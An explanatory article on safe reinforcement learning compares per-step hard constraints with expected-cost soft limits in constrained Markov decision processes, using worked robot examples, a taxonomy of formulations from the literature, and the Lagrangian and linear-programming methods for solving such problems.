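# Hard and soft constraints in safe reinforcement learning: per-step violation limits and expected-cost limits

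## What do the two kinds of safety limit require?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm. For example, a delivery drone should arrive quickly while staying within its permitted altitude range, and a program that plans medical treatment should improve the patient's condition without exceeding a maximum dose. Most applications are in robotics, driving and medicine, and more recently in fine-tuning language models.

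A soft constraint bounds the average amount of harm over many runs, so one run may go badly as long as enough others go well. A hard constraint rules out harm at every step of every run. The two kinds of constraint lead to different optimal behaviour even in very small problems, and they need different algorithms.

### Agents, rewards and costs

At each time step t, the learner, called the agent, observes the state s_t of its surroundings and chooses an action a_t. The surroundings then move to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives a reward r_t. This set-up is a Markov decision process. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state, and an episode is one run from a starting state to the end of the task. The surroundings are random, and often the policy is too, so the same policy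 can produce both good and bad episodes.

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + .... With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. The goal in ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the episodes the policy could produce.

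In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each step yields a cost c_t as well as a reward. The cost is a non-negative number that measures harm or the use of some resource, and it is often 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A CMDP can have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough to show how the limits work.

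A graded cost usually comes from a constraint function h, which measures how far a state is from the safety boundary. A state is safe when h ≤ 0 and violates the constraint when h > 0. For a car in a 50 km/h zone, h can be the speed minus 50. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) sets the cost to max(h, 0), so a car at 53 km/h incurs a cost of 3 and a car at 45 km/h incurs none. Without the cut-off at zero, driving slowly would incur negative costs, which could offset the cost of speeding when costs are added up.

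### The two problems in formulas

The expected-cost limit is the usual form of a soft constraint. It gives this problem:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t], subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

E stands for the average over episodes, each sum runs over the steps of one episode, and d is a number that the designer picks. Only the average of the episodes' total costs has to stay at or below d. A policy that costs 1 in every tenth episode and nothing otherwise has an expected cost of 0.1, and so does a policy that costs 100 once in a thousand episodes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about single steps, noting that a positive limit lets the agent reach states and actions whose cost is far above the limit, as long as it does so rarely.

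The per-step limit, a hard constraint in the most common sense of the term, keeps the objective and changes the condition:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t], subject to P(c_t ≤ ξ) = 1 at every step t

P is a probability, and ξ is the maximum cost allowed at any single step. Because the condition doesn't sum or average costs, a policy fails it if there is any chance that a single step's cost exceeds ξ. When the cost is 0 or 1, any ξ below 1 forbids all violations. With a graded cost, setting ξ = 0 does the same, and Li and colleagues write that case as h(s_t) ≤ 0 for all t. The condition also has no discount factor, so it treats a violation at step 20 exactly like one at step 0. In a discounted total with γ = 0.9, the violation at step 20 would add only 0.12.

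*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) describes soft constraints as appropriate for wear or battery use, which are acceptable if they stay low on average. A hard constraint suits the example in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass rests on a stable surface. A single release in mid-air breaks the glass, however rare such releases were in earlier episodes.

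### A corridor and a detour

Suppose a robot must cross a building once per episode by one of two routes. The corridor gives a reward of 10 but has a 0.2 probability of causing a violation, which has a cost of 1. The detour gives a reward of 6 and never causes a violation. The robot makes only one decision per episode, so discounting has no effect.

If the robot chooses the corridor with probability p, its expected cost is 0.2p and its expected reward is 10p + 6(1 − p), or 6 + 4p. The reward rises with p, so under an expected-cost limit of d = 0.1, the best policy uses the largest p that satisfies 0.2p ≤ 0.1, which is p = 0.5. On average, the robot then chooses the corridor at random in half of its episodes, earns a reward of 8 per episode, and causes a violation in one episode out of ten.

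The limit is the reason for the coin toss. Always taking the corridor has an expected cost of 0.2, which breaks the limit, while always taking the detour uses none of the allowance. Only a mixture of the two routes uses the allowance exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues report Altman's general result that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that stays the same over time but may have to randomise. They link the randomising to having several constraints, though the corridor example shows that one constraint is enough.

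Under the per-step limit, any p above zero leaves some chance of a violation, so the robot must always take the detour, and it earns 6. That is 2 units of reward per episode less than it earns under the soft limit, a drop of a quarter. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) say more generally, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that limits that hold with probability one usually bring more safety and less reward.

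The two problems also respond differently to small changes. If the designer raises the expected-cost limit d from 0.1 to 0.11, the best expected reward rises from 8 to 8.2, but violations rise by one per hundred episodes. At d = 0.2 the robot always takes the corridor, and at d = 0 it never does. A per-step limit on a cost of 0 or 1 cannot be adjusted gradually like this. It can also be impossible to meet. If the detour caused a violation once in a hundred trips, no policy would satisfy the per-step limit, while the expected-cost limit of 0.1 would still allow a policy that earns about 7.9.

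### Three separate choices

The corridor example combines two differences between the limits. The expected-cost limit applies to the sum of costs over an episode and has to hold only on average, while the per-step limit applies to the cost of each step and has to hold with probability one. A designer can make these two choices separately.

All four combinations occur in a longer example, where the robot makes ten crossings in each episode, with the same two routes at each crossing and no discounting.

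| The limit | Best expected reward | Violations under a best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of at most 1 on average | 80 | 1 per episode on average, with no cap on any one episode |
| Expected cost of at most 0.1 at each crossing | 80 | 1 per episode on average, with no cap on any one episode |
| Total cost of at most 1 in every episode | 77.9 | Never more than 1 |
| No violation at any crossing | 60 | None |

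If the expected total cost is limited to 1, the robot can make five trips through the corridor, since each has an expected cost of 0.2. It can make them at any crossings, such as the first five. An expected per-step limit of 0.1 rules out that plan, because each of those trips would have twice the allowed expected cost. The robot instead has to spread the risk by tossing a coin at every crossing to decide whether to use the corridor. Although this limit applies at each step, it still restricts only an average. With a coin toss at every crossing, about 65% of episodes contain a violation and about 26% contain two or more.

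The third row is a probability-one budget, which caps the total cost of every episode. The best plan is to take the corridor until the first violation and the detour from then on. No episode has two violations, but 89% have one, a larger share than under the coin tosses. The constraint guarantees only that the total cost stays within the cap, so when the cap is above zero, a reward-seeking agent will use the violations it allows. The robot must also remember whether it has had a violation yet. By tracking the remaining budget in this way, a designer can convert the budget into a per-step limit.

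Neither formula specifies when the limit has to hold. Learning produces a sequence of policies, and Zhao and colleagues distinguish safety after convergence, where only the final policy has to satisfy the limit, from safety during training, where every policy must. Suppose the robot does not know how dangerous the corridor is and tries it a hundred times, causing about twenty violations. If it then always takes the detour, its final policy satisfies the per-step limit, but the robot was not safe during training. To avoid those violations, it would have needed to know something in advance. The methods that Zhao and colleagues review for safety during training rely on either substantial prior knowledge of the environment or a safe policy to start from.

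Authors differ on whether the limits must hold during training or only once the policy is in use, and they don't always state their choice prominently. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of the field as satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment. Wagner and colleagues consider only the policy that goes into use, assuming that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, train on a fixed set of recorded data. Their agent does not act in the world while it learns, so only the final policy needs a guarantee.

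Wachi and colleagues find that algorithms for summed limits usually aim at safety after convergence, while algorithms for per-step limits that must hold with probability one typically aim at safety during training as well. This is only a convention in the field, and there are exceptions. Their survey lists an algorithm called DOPE that keeps expected cost within its limit throughout training. A guarantee of safety "during training" may therefore still allow violations during training if the limit is an average.

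### Seven formulations

Wachi and colleagues sort the literature into seven formulations, all with the objective of maximizing expected return. In the table, d is the limit for a whole episode, ξ is the limit for a single step, and δ is an allowed probability. "Almost surely" means "with probability one".

| No. | Formulation | Condition | Cost taken | Must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected cumulative | E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d | Summed | On average |
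| 2 | State constraint | E[Σ γ^t · 1(s_t unsafe)] ≤ d | Summed | On average |
| 3 | Joint chance constraint | P(some s_t is unsafe) ≤ δ | Any violation in the episode | Except with probability δ |
| 4 | Expected instantaneous | E[c_t] ≤ ξ_t at every t | Per step | On average |
| 5 | Almost surely cumulative | P(Σ γ^t c_t ≤ d) = 1 | Summed | With probability one |
| 6 | Almost surely instantaneous, fixed limit | P(c_t ≤ ξ) = 1 at every t | Per step | With probability one |
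| 7 | Almost surely instantaneous, changing limit | P(c_t ≤ ξ_t) = 1 at every t | Per step | With probability one |

Formulation 1 is the expected-cost limit, and formulation 6 is the per-step limit. Formulations 4 and 5 are the mixed cases from the ten crossings. Formulation 7 lets the limit change from step to step, as a speed limit can change along a road. The joint chance constraint falls between a limit on average cost and a guarantee that no step violates the limit.

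Formulation 2 limits the average discounted number of visits to unsafe states. It does not ban those states, though the name "state constraint" may suggest that it does. It is formulation 1 with 1(s_t unsafe) as the cost, which equals 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere. The robot that tosses a coin in front of the corridor satisfies it at d = 0.1.

Formulation 1 is among the most popular, and Wachi and colleagues give a mathematical reason. Costs add up over an episode just as rewards do, so a designer can multiply the cost by a weight, combine it with the reward, and apply an ordinary learning algorithm to the result. They also note that the algorithms in the widely used open-source libraries mostly address formulations 1 and 5. A researcher who uses an existing algorithm has therefore probably accepted a limit on total cost, whether or not that kind of limit suits the task.

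One task can also combine several kinds of limit. In a treatment-planning example from Kushwaha and colleagues, one limit sets a maximum for every dose and another bounds the probability of death. For robots, *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) observes that limits on the commands to the machine are typically hard, whereas limits on its state may be soft.

### How authors use "hard" and "soft"

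Papers do not always use "soft" and "hard" to mark these distinctions. Li and colleagues use "soft" for a limit on expected cumulative cost and "hard" for a condition on every state the agent visits, matching the two formulas above. Many others do the same, but the literature contains at least four other conventions.

Some papers distinguish hard from soft constraints by the size of the limit. Liu and colleagues call a constraint hard when the limit equals the lowest cost any trajectory can have, usually zero, and soft when the limit is higher. Wagner and colleagues likewise pursue "hard constraints" by setting the expected-cost limit to exactly zero. Their formula is the one other authors call soft, with the limit d set to 0.

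"Hard" and "soft" can also describe the strength of the assurance. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety. Hard constraints hold at all times, probabilistic constraints hold with at least a stated probability, and soft constraints only encourage the system to comply. Their soft level includes both a penalty in the objective for exceeding a limit and a bound on the expected total cost, which are rather different. Bouvier (2024), in *Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, adopts the three levels and describes soft constraints as encouragement through the reward, without guarantees. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) also places reward penalties at the soft end of its scale, together with Lagrangian methods, which adjust the penalty weight on cost until the agent meets a limit.

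An expected-cost limit caps the rate of violations, whereas a penalty sets only how much reward each violation takes away, and the rate follows from that. Suppose the designer sets no limit and subtracts 15 from the reward for each violation. The corridor then yields 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7 on average, which still beats the detour's 6, so the robot takes the corridor every time. It causes a violation in one episode out of five, twice the rate that the limit of 0.1 allows.

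These conventions give different labels to a per-step limit with some tolerance, such as a rule that a car may exceed the speed limit by at most 5 km/h at any moment (c_t ≤ 5 at every step). Zhao and colleagues call such a bound hard because it applies at every step. Zheng and colleagues call it soft because it still permits some violation. They reserve "hard" for zero violation in every state, and they also class Sauté RL, a method for the probability-one budget, as soft. Bouvier also classes methods for such per-step problems as soft, but because they cannot guarantee that the learned policy complies. A formula and a learned policy can deserve different labels, and Li and colleagues acknowledge this about their own method. Its constraint is hard in the formulation, but the algorithm learns its estimates of safety from data, so they check the safety of the trained policy by experiment.

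*HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of game-like tasks in which agents act on what they see, uses "hard" and "soft" to describe versions of the environment. In one game, the agent moves between platforms above lava. In the soft version it can step on the lava and lose some health, within a cost budget, while in the hard version any contact ends the episode. Contact has a worse consequence in the hard version but is still possible, so a policy that ends one episode in ten in the lava could satisfy an expected-cost limit there.

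*Hard* has another meaning in the theory of online learning, where researchers add up how far an algorithm exceeds its limit over many episodes. In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026), for example, hard violation is a total in which episodes below the limit do not cancel out episodes above it. If the robot alternates between always taking the corridor in one episode and always taking the detour in the next, with a limit of 0.1, its expected cost is 0.1 above the limit in the first and 0.1 below it in the second. The ordinary total for the two episodes is zero, but the hard total grows by 0.1 with every corridor episode. The hard total is still based on expected costs, so a robot that tosses its coin before every episode has a hard violation of exactly zero, even though it causes a violation in one episode out of ten.

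## What can still go wrong when an expected-cost limit is met?

A robot can meet an expected-cost limit and still have a collision in every episode, provided that the collisions come late enough.

### Late violations

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a violation with a cost of 1 adds 1 to the total at step 0, but only 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, at step 500. A discounted limit of 0.1 therefore allows a robot to collide at step 0 in one episode out of ten, or to collide sixteen times in a row from step 500 onward in every episode. If the robot has no violations in the first 688 steps, it can violate the constraint at every step after that and still keep its discounted cost just under 0.1.

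A controller that makes ten decisions a second reaches step 500 in 50 seconds, so these violations need not lie in the distant future. The weights suit a task in which each episode has a 1% chance of ending after each step. Only about 0.66% of those episodes last until step 500, and the discounted total is the expected number of violations. If every episode runs for a thousand steps, the weights understate late harm, and the designer can leave the discount out of the cost. An undiscounted limit of 0.1 allows a collision at step 500 in one episode out of ten, the same as at any other step.

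### Easy and dangerous starts

Suppose a delivery robot starts half of its episodes in an empty warehouse, where it earns a reward of 6 and can do no harm. It starts the other half in a crowded yard, where it can drive around the crowd for a reward of 6 or cut through for a reward of 10, but cutting through always causes a collision with a cost of 1. Under an expected-cost limit of 0.5 per episode, the best policy cuts through the crowd every time the robot starts in the yard. Collisions then happen in half of all episodes, which is exactly the limit, and the average reward is 8.

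Li and colleagues criticise the expected-cost limit for pooling starting states in this way. If the designer applied the limit of 0.5 to the yard on its own, the robot could cut through in only half of its yard episodes, earning 8 there and 7 overall. The pooled limit allows one more unit of reward overall because the yard episodes use the allowance that the warehouse episodes cannot use.

Tercan and Ozay (2025) derive the general version of this comparison in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. If some policy can meet the limit from each starting state, the best reward for a mixture of starting states is at least the average of the best rewards for each state taken separately.

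The best policy also depends on the proportions of the mixture. If the yard's share of episodes rises from 50% to 80%, the old policy has an expected cost of 0.8 and breaks the limit. To comply, the robot can cut through in at most 62.5% of its yard episodes. An ordinary Markov decision process has a single policy that is best from every starting state, but Tercan and Ozay point out that a CMDP generally has no such policy. The designer has to either solve the problem again when the mixture changes or let the policy depend on the starting state, which requires solving a separate problem for each one. Tercan and Ozay use the solution for the old mixture to derive bounds on the best reward under a new one, which helps a designer judge whether solving again is worth the computation. An average limit also pools costs across prompts when developers fine-tune a language model.

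### Credits and unused slack

Signed costs, such as speed minus 50 without the cut-off at zero, can hide a violation within a single episode. If a car drives at 90 km/h for one second, it incurs a cost of 40, and forty seconds at 49 km/h then add −40. The total is zero, although the car exceeded the limit by 40 km/h.

The cut-off removes the credits, but Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, identify a similar offset that remains. When the limit applies to an episode's total cost, low-cost steps make room for high-cost ones. For example, a 100-step episode with a total limit of 10 can include ten steps with a cost of 1 if the other ninety have a cost of 0. Xiong and colleagues instead count max(c − τ, 0) at each step, where c is the step's cost and τ is the highest safe cost, so a harmless step cannot compensate for a dangerous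 one.

An expected-cost limit lets low costs at some times offset high costs at others. Whether this is a fault depends on what the cost measures. Offsetting is reasonable for fuel use, since a litre saved on one stretch of road makes up for a litre wasted on another, but it is a fault when the cost measures crashes, because gentle driving at other times does not undo a crash.

### Why the best plan can look wrong halfway through

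Once the delivery robot is in the yard, the expected cost of the rest of its episode is 1, twice the limit. Anyone who applied the limit at that moment would call the policy infeasible, although it is optimal for the problem the designer posed. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy that is optimal from the start remains optimal from every state it can reach. Many methods for computing policies rely on this property, called Bellman's principle of optimality.

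Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the principle can fail under a limit on expected frequencies, even when the optimal policy is unique. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, set out his example in a reply. With probability 0.5, the process falls into a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent makes its only decision:

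| Action at y | Reward per step | Time in bad states afterwards | Expected time in bad states, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | $10 | 5% | 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5% = 12.5% |
| b | $20 | 10% | 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15% |

Only action a meets the 12.5% limit when evaluated from the start. When evaluated from y, action b also meets it, at 10%, and earns twice as much as a. The original plan now looks too cautious, whereas the plan for the yard looked too reckless. In both cases, the average still includes branches that the process did not enter.

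Haviv's counterexample proves that the principle can fail, but not that it fails in every constrained problem. It concerns long-run averages in a multichain process, meaning one that can settle in separate regions with no way between them. If the process always ended up in the same region, its long-run average would not depend on the start and this conflict would not arise. That assumption would not remove the conflict for the delivery robot, because a total over a short episode still depends on where the episode began.

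Chong and colleagues reply that action a is still optimal at y, but under a different limit. The region outside the agent's control uses 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the 0.125 available, leaving 0.025. Since the process reaches y only half the time, the remaining limit there is 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05, and only action a meets it. The same calculation for the yard gives 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the robot may cut through every time.

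A controller that replans during an episode needs this adjusted limit. If it replans at y with the original 12.5% limit, it chooses b, and its expected time in bad states, measured from the start, rises to 15%. Each decision then appears to meet the limit when the agent makes it, but the policy as a whole exceeds it.

The adjustment can also make a limit meaningless in rare situations. Chong and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to be broke at most 30% of the time, on average, and has a tiny chance of winning the lottery. Without a win, the person can live prudently and be broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is one in a thousand, their formula sets the remaining limit after a win at about 100, even though being broke all the time is only a value of 1. The winner can squander everything and still meet the limit, because such a rare event hardly affects the average.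 Similarly, if a robot has a limit of 0.1 and an emergency arises in one episode in a thousand, the emergency could carry an expected cost of up to 100 if all other episodes were harmless. The robot might earn more reward by using its allowance elsewhere, but the limit gives it no reason to take special care in the emergency.

Whether a limit should change with past events is debatable. Chong and colleagues connect the problem to time consistency, the idea that decisions should not depend on scenarios that can no longer occur. At y, the agent already knows that it has escaped the uncontrollable region, yet that region still rules out action b. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) defines a policy as time consistent if, at every stage and given the history so far, the rest of the policy is optimal. Whether a policy meets this definition depends on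 the standard of optimality used at each later stage. For a given policy that no other policy uniformly beats, the paper constructs standards under which the policy is time consistent. Calling such a policy inconsistent therefore assumes that the original limit should apply unchanged at every stage.

Haviv preferred a sample-path constraint, which requires the long-run average cost of each run to stay within the limit with probability one. Ross and Varadarajan (1991) had already studied such constraints in *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint*. A policy that meets the limit from the start also meets it from every state it can reach, so the lottery winner could no longer squander the money. But no policy would meet the limit in Haviv's own example, because half of all runs end in the region where bad states take up 20% of the time.

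Chong and colleagues propose constraining only what a decision can influence. The designer would drop the limit for the uncontrollable region and apply 12.5% separately to the regions behind a and b. Action b is then the best choice from both the start and y, but the overall expected time in bad states is 15%. That is reasonable if 12.5% was a standard for the agent's conduct, but too high if it was the most total harm the designer could accept.

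### Applying the limit after every history

A designer can also write the consistency requirement into the problem. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, limit the expected discounted cost of the remaining episode after every history that the policy can produce:

E[c_t + γc_{t+1} + γ²c_{t+2} + ... | history up to t] ≤ θ(s_t)

Here θ(s_t) is a threshold for the current state. One example in the paper is a robot that reaches a narrow passage near people, where a low collision risk averaged over the whole deployment is not enough. The condition restarts the discounting at each step, so a collision that is certain to happen at step 500 has a cost of 1 when the robot gets there, and a threshold of 0.1 forbids it. If the threshold in the yard is 0.5, the delivery robot may cut through the yard at most half the time.

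The stricter condition makes the problem harder to solve. In an example from Gan and Mandal, an episode begins in s1 or s2 with equal probability and then always passes through s3. The only reward comes from an action at s3 that yields a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The threshold is 0 at s1 and 1 at the other two states. A policy that depends only on the current state must never take the action, because the episode may have begun in s1, so its return is 0. A policy that also depends on the starting state can take the action after s2, for an average return of γ/2, or 0.45 with γ = 0.9.

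Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best policy without memory is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Allowing the policy to use memory makes the problem tractable. Their algorithm approximates, for each state, the set of reward and cost pairs that a compliant policy can achieve from there. During an episode, the agent carries a target pair from step to step instead of the full history. The resulting policy comes within a chosen margin of the best reward and exceeds each threshold by at most another chosen margin.

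The requirement still limits an average, and the allowance resets at every step. A robot with a 0.001 chance of a violation at every step has an expected discounted cost of 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.1 at γ = 0.99. It meets a threshold of 0.1 after every history, but about 63% of its thousand-step episodes contain a violation.

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2023), in *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*, seek a deterministic policy whose probability of ever reaching a forbidden state stays below a threshold from every state. Learning such a policy can be unstable. An action may look safe if the agent acts cautiously afterwards, but unsafe once the agent chooses it regularly, so a simple learner can keep switching between adopting and rejecting it. They prove that one update rule is stable, but it only partly meets their requirements and produces conservative policies. They also propose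 a less conservative heuristic, which is stable on their test example.

### The case for limiting an average

For many costs, the operator cares about the average. Suppose a company makes 10,000 deliveries a year, with independent delays that average 2 minutes and have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The total delay is then about 20,000 minutes, with a standard deviation of 500 minutes, or 2.5%, so a limit on the expected delay controls the yearly total quite closely. A fleet's fuel bills and tyre wear behave similarly, and a designer who capped them at every step would give up reward to prevent fluctuations that do not matter.

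Noise and delay cannot be zero in most tasks. A drone makes some noise on every flight, and a gust of wind can push it off course whatever its controller does. If one policy strays from the permitted corridor once in ten flights and another once in ten thousand, both violate a strict ban on straying, but their average costs differ. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their hard formulation has no solution when an episode starts in a state from which no policy can stay safe.

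Limiting average use of a physical resource is not always enough. Wagner and colleagues give the example of a robot that must finish its mission before its battery runs out. If the battery holds 100 units and the robot uses 60 on half of its missions and 120 on the other half, average use is 90, but the robot fails half its missions. A limit on average use can control the electricity bill, but it doesn't ensure that the robot completes each mission. Even for online services, where operators accept some slowness or downtime as an "error budget", Gan and Mandal consider it unacceptable to enter a congested state from which the expected future violations are too high.

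### Where the defence stops

The argument for averages assumes that a good episode can make up for a bad one. Li and colleagues describe violations in physical systems as having "no statistical remedy". For the delivery company, a day without delays offsets a slow day in the yearly total, but a thousand trips without a collision do not help the person the robot hits on the next one.

Wagner and colleagues argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is meaningfully "acceptable", so a positive limit mixes the definition of the task with a setting of the algorithm. They cite the limit of 25 used in Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, as an example of common practice, and say that such limits make training brittle and dependent on the environment. Li and colleagues add that the best limit varies from task to task. If designers choose a limit because training works well with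 it, the limit does not reflect how much harm is tolerable.

When every available policy carries some risk of catastrophe, someone still has to choose among them, and the expected number of catastrophes is an obvious measure. The claim that no rate is acceptable therefore goes too far if it rules out comparing rates. Wagner and colleagues aim for zero cost "with high reliability", which leaves some room for failure. Their objection is stronger against harm that the agent could have avoided. The delivery robot can always drive around the crowd, and it collides only because the shortcut earns 4 more. Under a limit of 0.5, those collisions count the same as unavoidable ones.

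Combining minor and severe harms in one cost creates a similar problem. Suppose a scuffed wall has a cost of 1, an injury has a cost of 100, and the limit is an average of 1 per episode. A robot that scuffs one wall per episode just meets the limit. If it learns to avoid the walls, it can injure someone once every hundred episodes and still comply. Raising the cost of an injury to 1,000 makes the permitted injuries ten times rarer, but the robot can still offset them by scuffing fewer walls. A separate limit for injuries prevents this, and the designer can keep the average limit for scuffed walls.

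## How do algorithms learn to meet an expected-cost limit?

Problems with an expected-cost limit are fairly easy to solve, because both the return and the expected cost depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state. For a small problem with known transition probabilities, standard optimisation software finds the best policy exactly. For larger problems, most algorithms subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and adjust the penalty's weight while the agent learns. A well-known alternative, Constrained Policy Optimization, limits the estimated cost of each new policy directly.

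### Counting visits

The occupancy measure of a policy, x(s, a), is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted:

x(s, a) = Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

Each visit to a state-action pair (s, a) yields an expected reward r(s, a) and an expected cost c(s, a). The expected return is therefore the sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs, and the expected cost is the sum of x(s, a) c(s, a), so both are linear in x.

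Expected costs are not linear in the policy's own probabilities. Suppose a robot enters a storeroom with probability p and, once inside, takes a shortcut with probability q. It then takes pq shortcuts per episode on average. That is one shortcut when p = q = 1 and none when p = q = 0, but the policy halfway between them, with p = q = 0.5, takes 0.25 shortcuts instead of 0.5. Averaging the two policies' visits does give 0.5 shortcuts. The policy with p = 0.5 and q = 1 has exactly these average visits, because it enters the storeroom half the time and always takes the shortcut there.

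The visits also have to fit the way the surroundings behave. The expected visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there, ρ(s), plus the discounted arrivals from other states and from the state itself. Kushwaha and colleagues set out the resulting linear program, following Altman's 1999 book. Without their scaling factor of 1 − γ, it is:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d, x(s, a) ≥ 0, and, for every state s,

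Σ_a x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

The designer recovers the policy by dividing x(s, a) by the total visits to s.

For the robot that chooses once between the corridor and the detour, the program maximises 10x_c + 6x_d subject to x_c + x_d = 1 and 0.2x_c ≤ 0.1. A linear program of this kind always has an optimum at a corner of the allowed region. Without the cost limit, the corners are the two deterministic policies. The limit removes the corner where the robot always takes the corridor and adds one at x_c = 0.5, which is the coin toss. In a larger problem with one limit, a corner has at most one more positive x(s, a) than there are visited states, so some optimal policy randomises in at most one state.

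The occupancy measure does not show how violations are spread over episodes. In the example with ten crossings, the robot could toss a coin to choose its route at every crossing, or toss once at the start and use the same route ten times. Both plans average one violation per episode, so either both meet an expected-cost limit or neither does. But tossing once lowers the share of episodes with at least one violation from about 65% to about 45%.

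The linear program has one variable for every state-action pair, and solving it requires the transition probabilities. A simulated four-legged robot whose state is 32 numbers would have 10^32 states if a designer divided each number into only ten levels. Algorithms for such robots have to estimate rewards and costs from experience, usually with a neural network as the policy.

### A price for cost

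The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by charging the agent for cost. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy and J_c(π) its expected cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ is zero or more. For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximises the total of r − λc. Any ordinary learning algorithm can search for it.

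In the corridor example, the corridor is worth 10 − 0.2λ on average and the detour is worth 6, so they are equal at λ = 20. The robot always takes the corridor when λ is lower and never takes it when λ is higher.

Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at λ. A policy that meets the limit has J_c − d ≤ 0, so its L is at least as high as its return. Therefore g(λ) is never below the best return available under the limit, and the dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes g. In the corridor example, g(λ) is 10 − 0.1λ when λ is below 20 and 6 + 0.1λ when it is above. The minimum of g, reached at λ = 20, is 8, which is also the best reward under the limit. This λ is also the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is loosened, here 20 units of reward per unit of d.

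The slope of g is d − J_c, where J_c is the expected cost of the best policy at the current price. Moving λ downhill gives the standard update:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d))

The step size α is positive, so the Lagrange multiplier rises while the agent's expected cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

### When the dual problem gives the right answer

In many optimisation problems, the minimum of g is higher than the best achievable reward, and the difference is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that problems with expected-cost limits have no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. The second assumption, known as Slater's condition, holds in the corridor example because the detour has a cost of 0 and the limit is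 0.1. It fails when the limit is zero, because costs cannot be negative.

The proof averages the visits of different policies. Averaging the visits of the best policies for limits of 0 and 0.2 gives the visits of a policy whose cost is at most 0.1 and whose reward is halfway between theirs, so the best reward at a limit of 0.1 is at least that high. The same holds for any two limits, which makes the best reward a concave function of the limit. In the corridor example, it is 6 + 20d up to d = 0.2 and stays at 10 after that. Because the function is concave, a single penalty per unit of cost is enough to describe the trade-off at the chosen limit.

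The theorem covers every possible randomised policy, but the gap can return if the set of policies is restricted. If the robot could follow only deterministic policies, its best reward under the limit would be 6, but the minimum of g would still be 8. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues bound the gap by how closely the network can match an arbitrary policy. Suppose rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, γ is 0.99, the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within a total difference of 0.001 in every state, and the multiplier for a slightly tighter limit is 20. The bound on the gap is then (1 + 20) × 0.001 / 0.01 = 2.1, compared with a highest possible return of 100. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use cannot come close to every policy, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance.

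Even when the gap is zero, knowing the right multiplier is not enough to determine the right policy. At λ = 20, every policy in the corridor example has the same penalised reward, including the ones that break the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that a zero gap makes finding the multiplier seem like the only difficulty that constrained learning adds to ordinary learning.

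Paternain and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that alternates between solving the penalised problem and updating λ. They show that g gets close to its minimum if the learner comes within a fixed error of the best policy for every λ. This result doesn't bound the cost of the last policy. At λ = 19.8, for instance, g is 8.02, close to its minimum of 8, but the robot takes the corridor every time and incurs twice the permitted cost.

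### Why the price oscillates

Suppose the designer starts at λ = 0 with α = 3 and lets the robot learn the best policy for each value of λ. While the robot always takes the corridor, each update raises λ by 3 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.3. The first 67 policies all break the limit. Then λ reaches 20.1, the robot switches to the detour, and the next update lowers λ to 19.8. After that, the robot alternates between always taking the corridor and always taking the detour. A smaller α reduces the swings in λ, but the policy still alternates between the two routes, and λ takes longer to reach the critical value.

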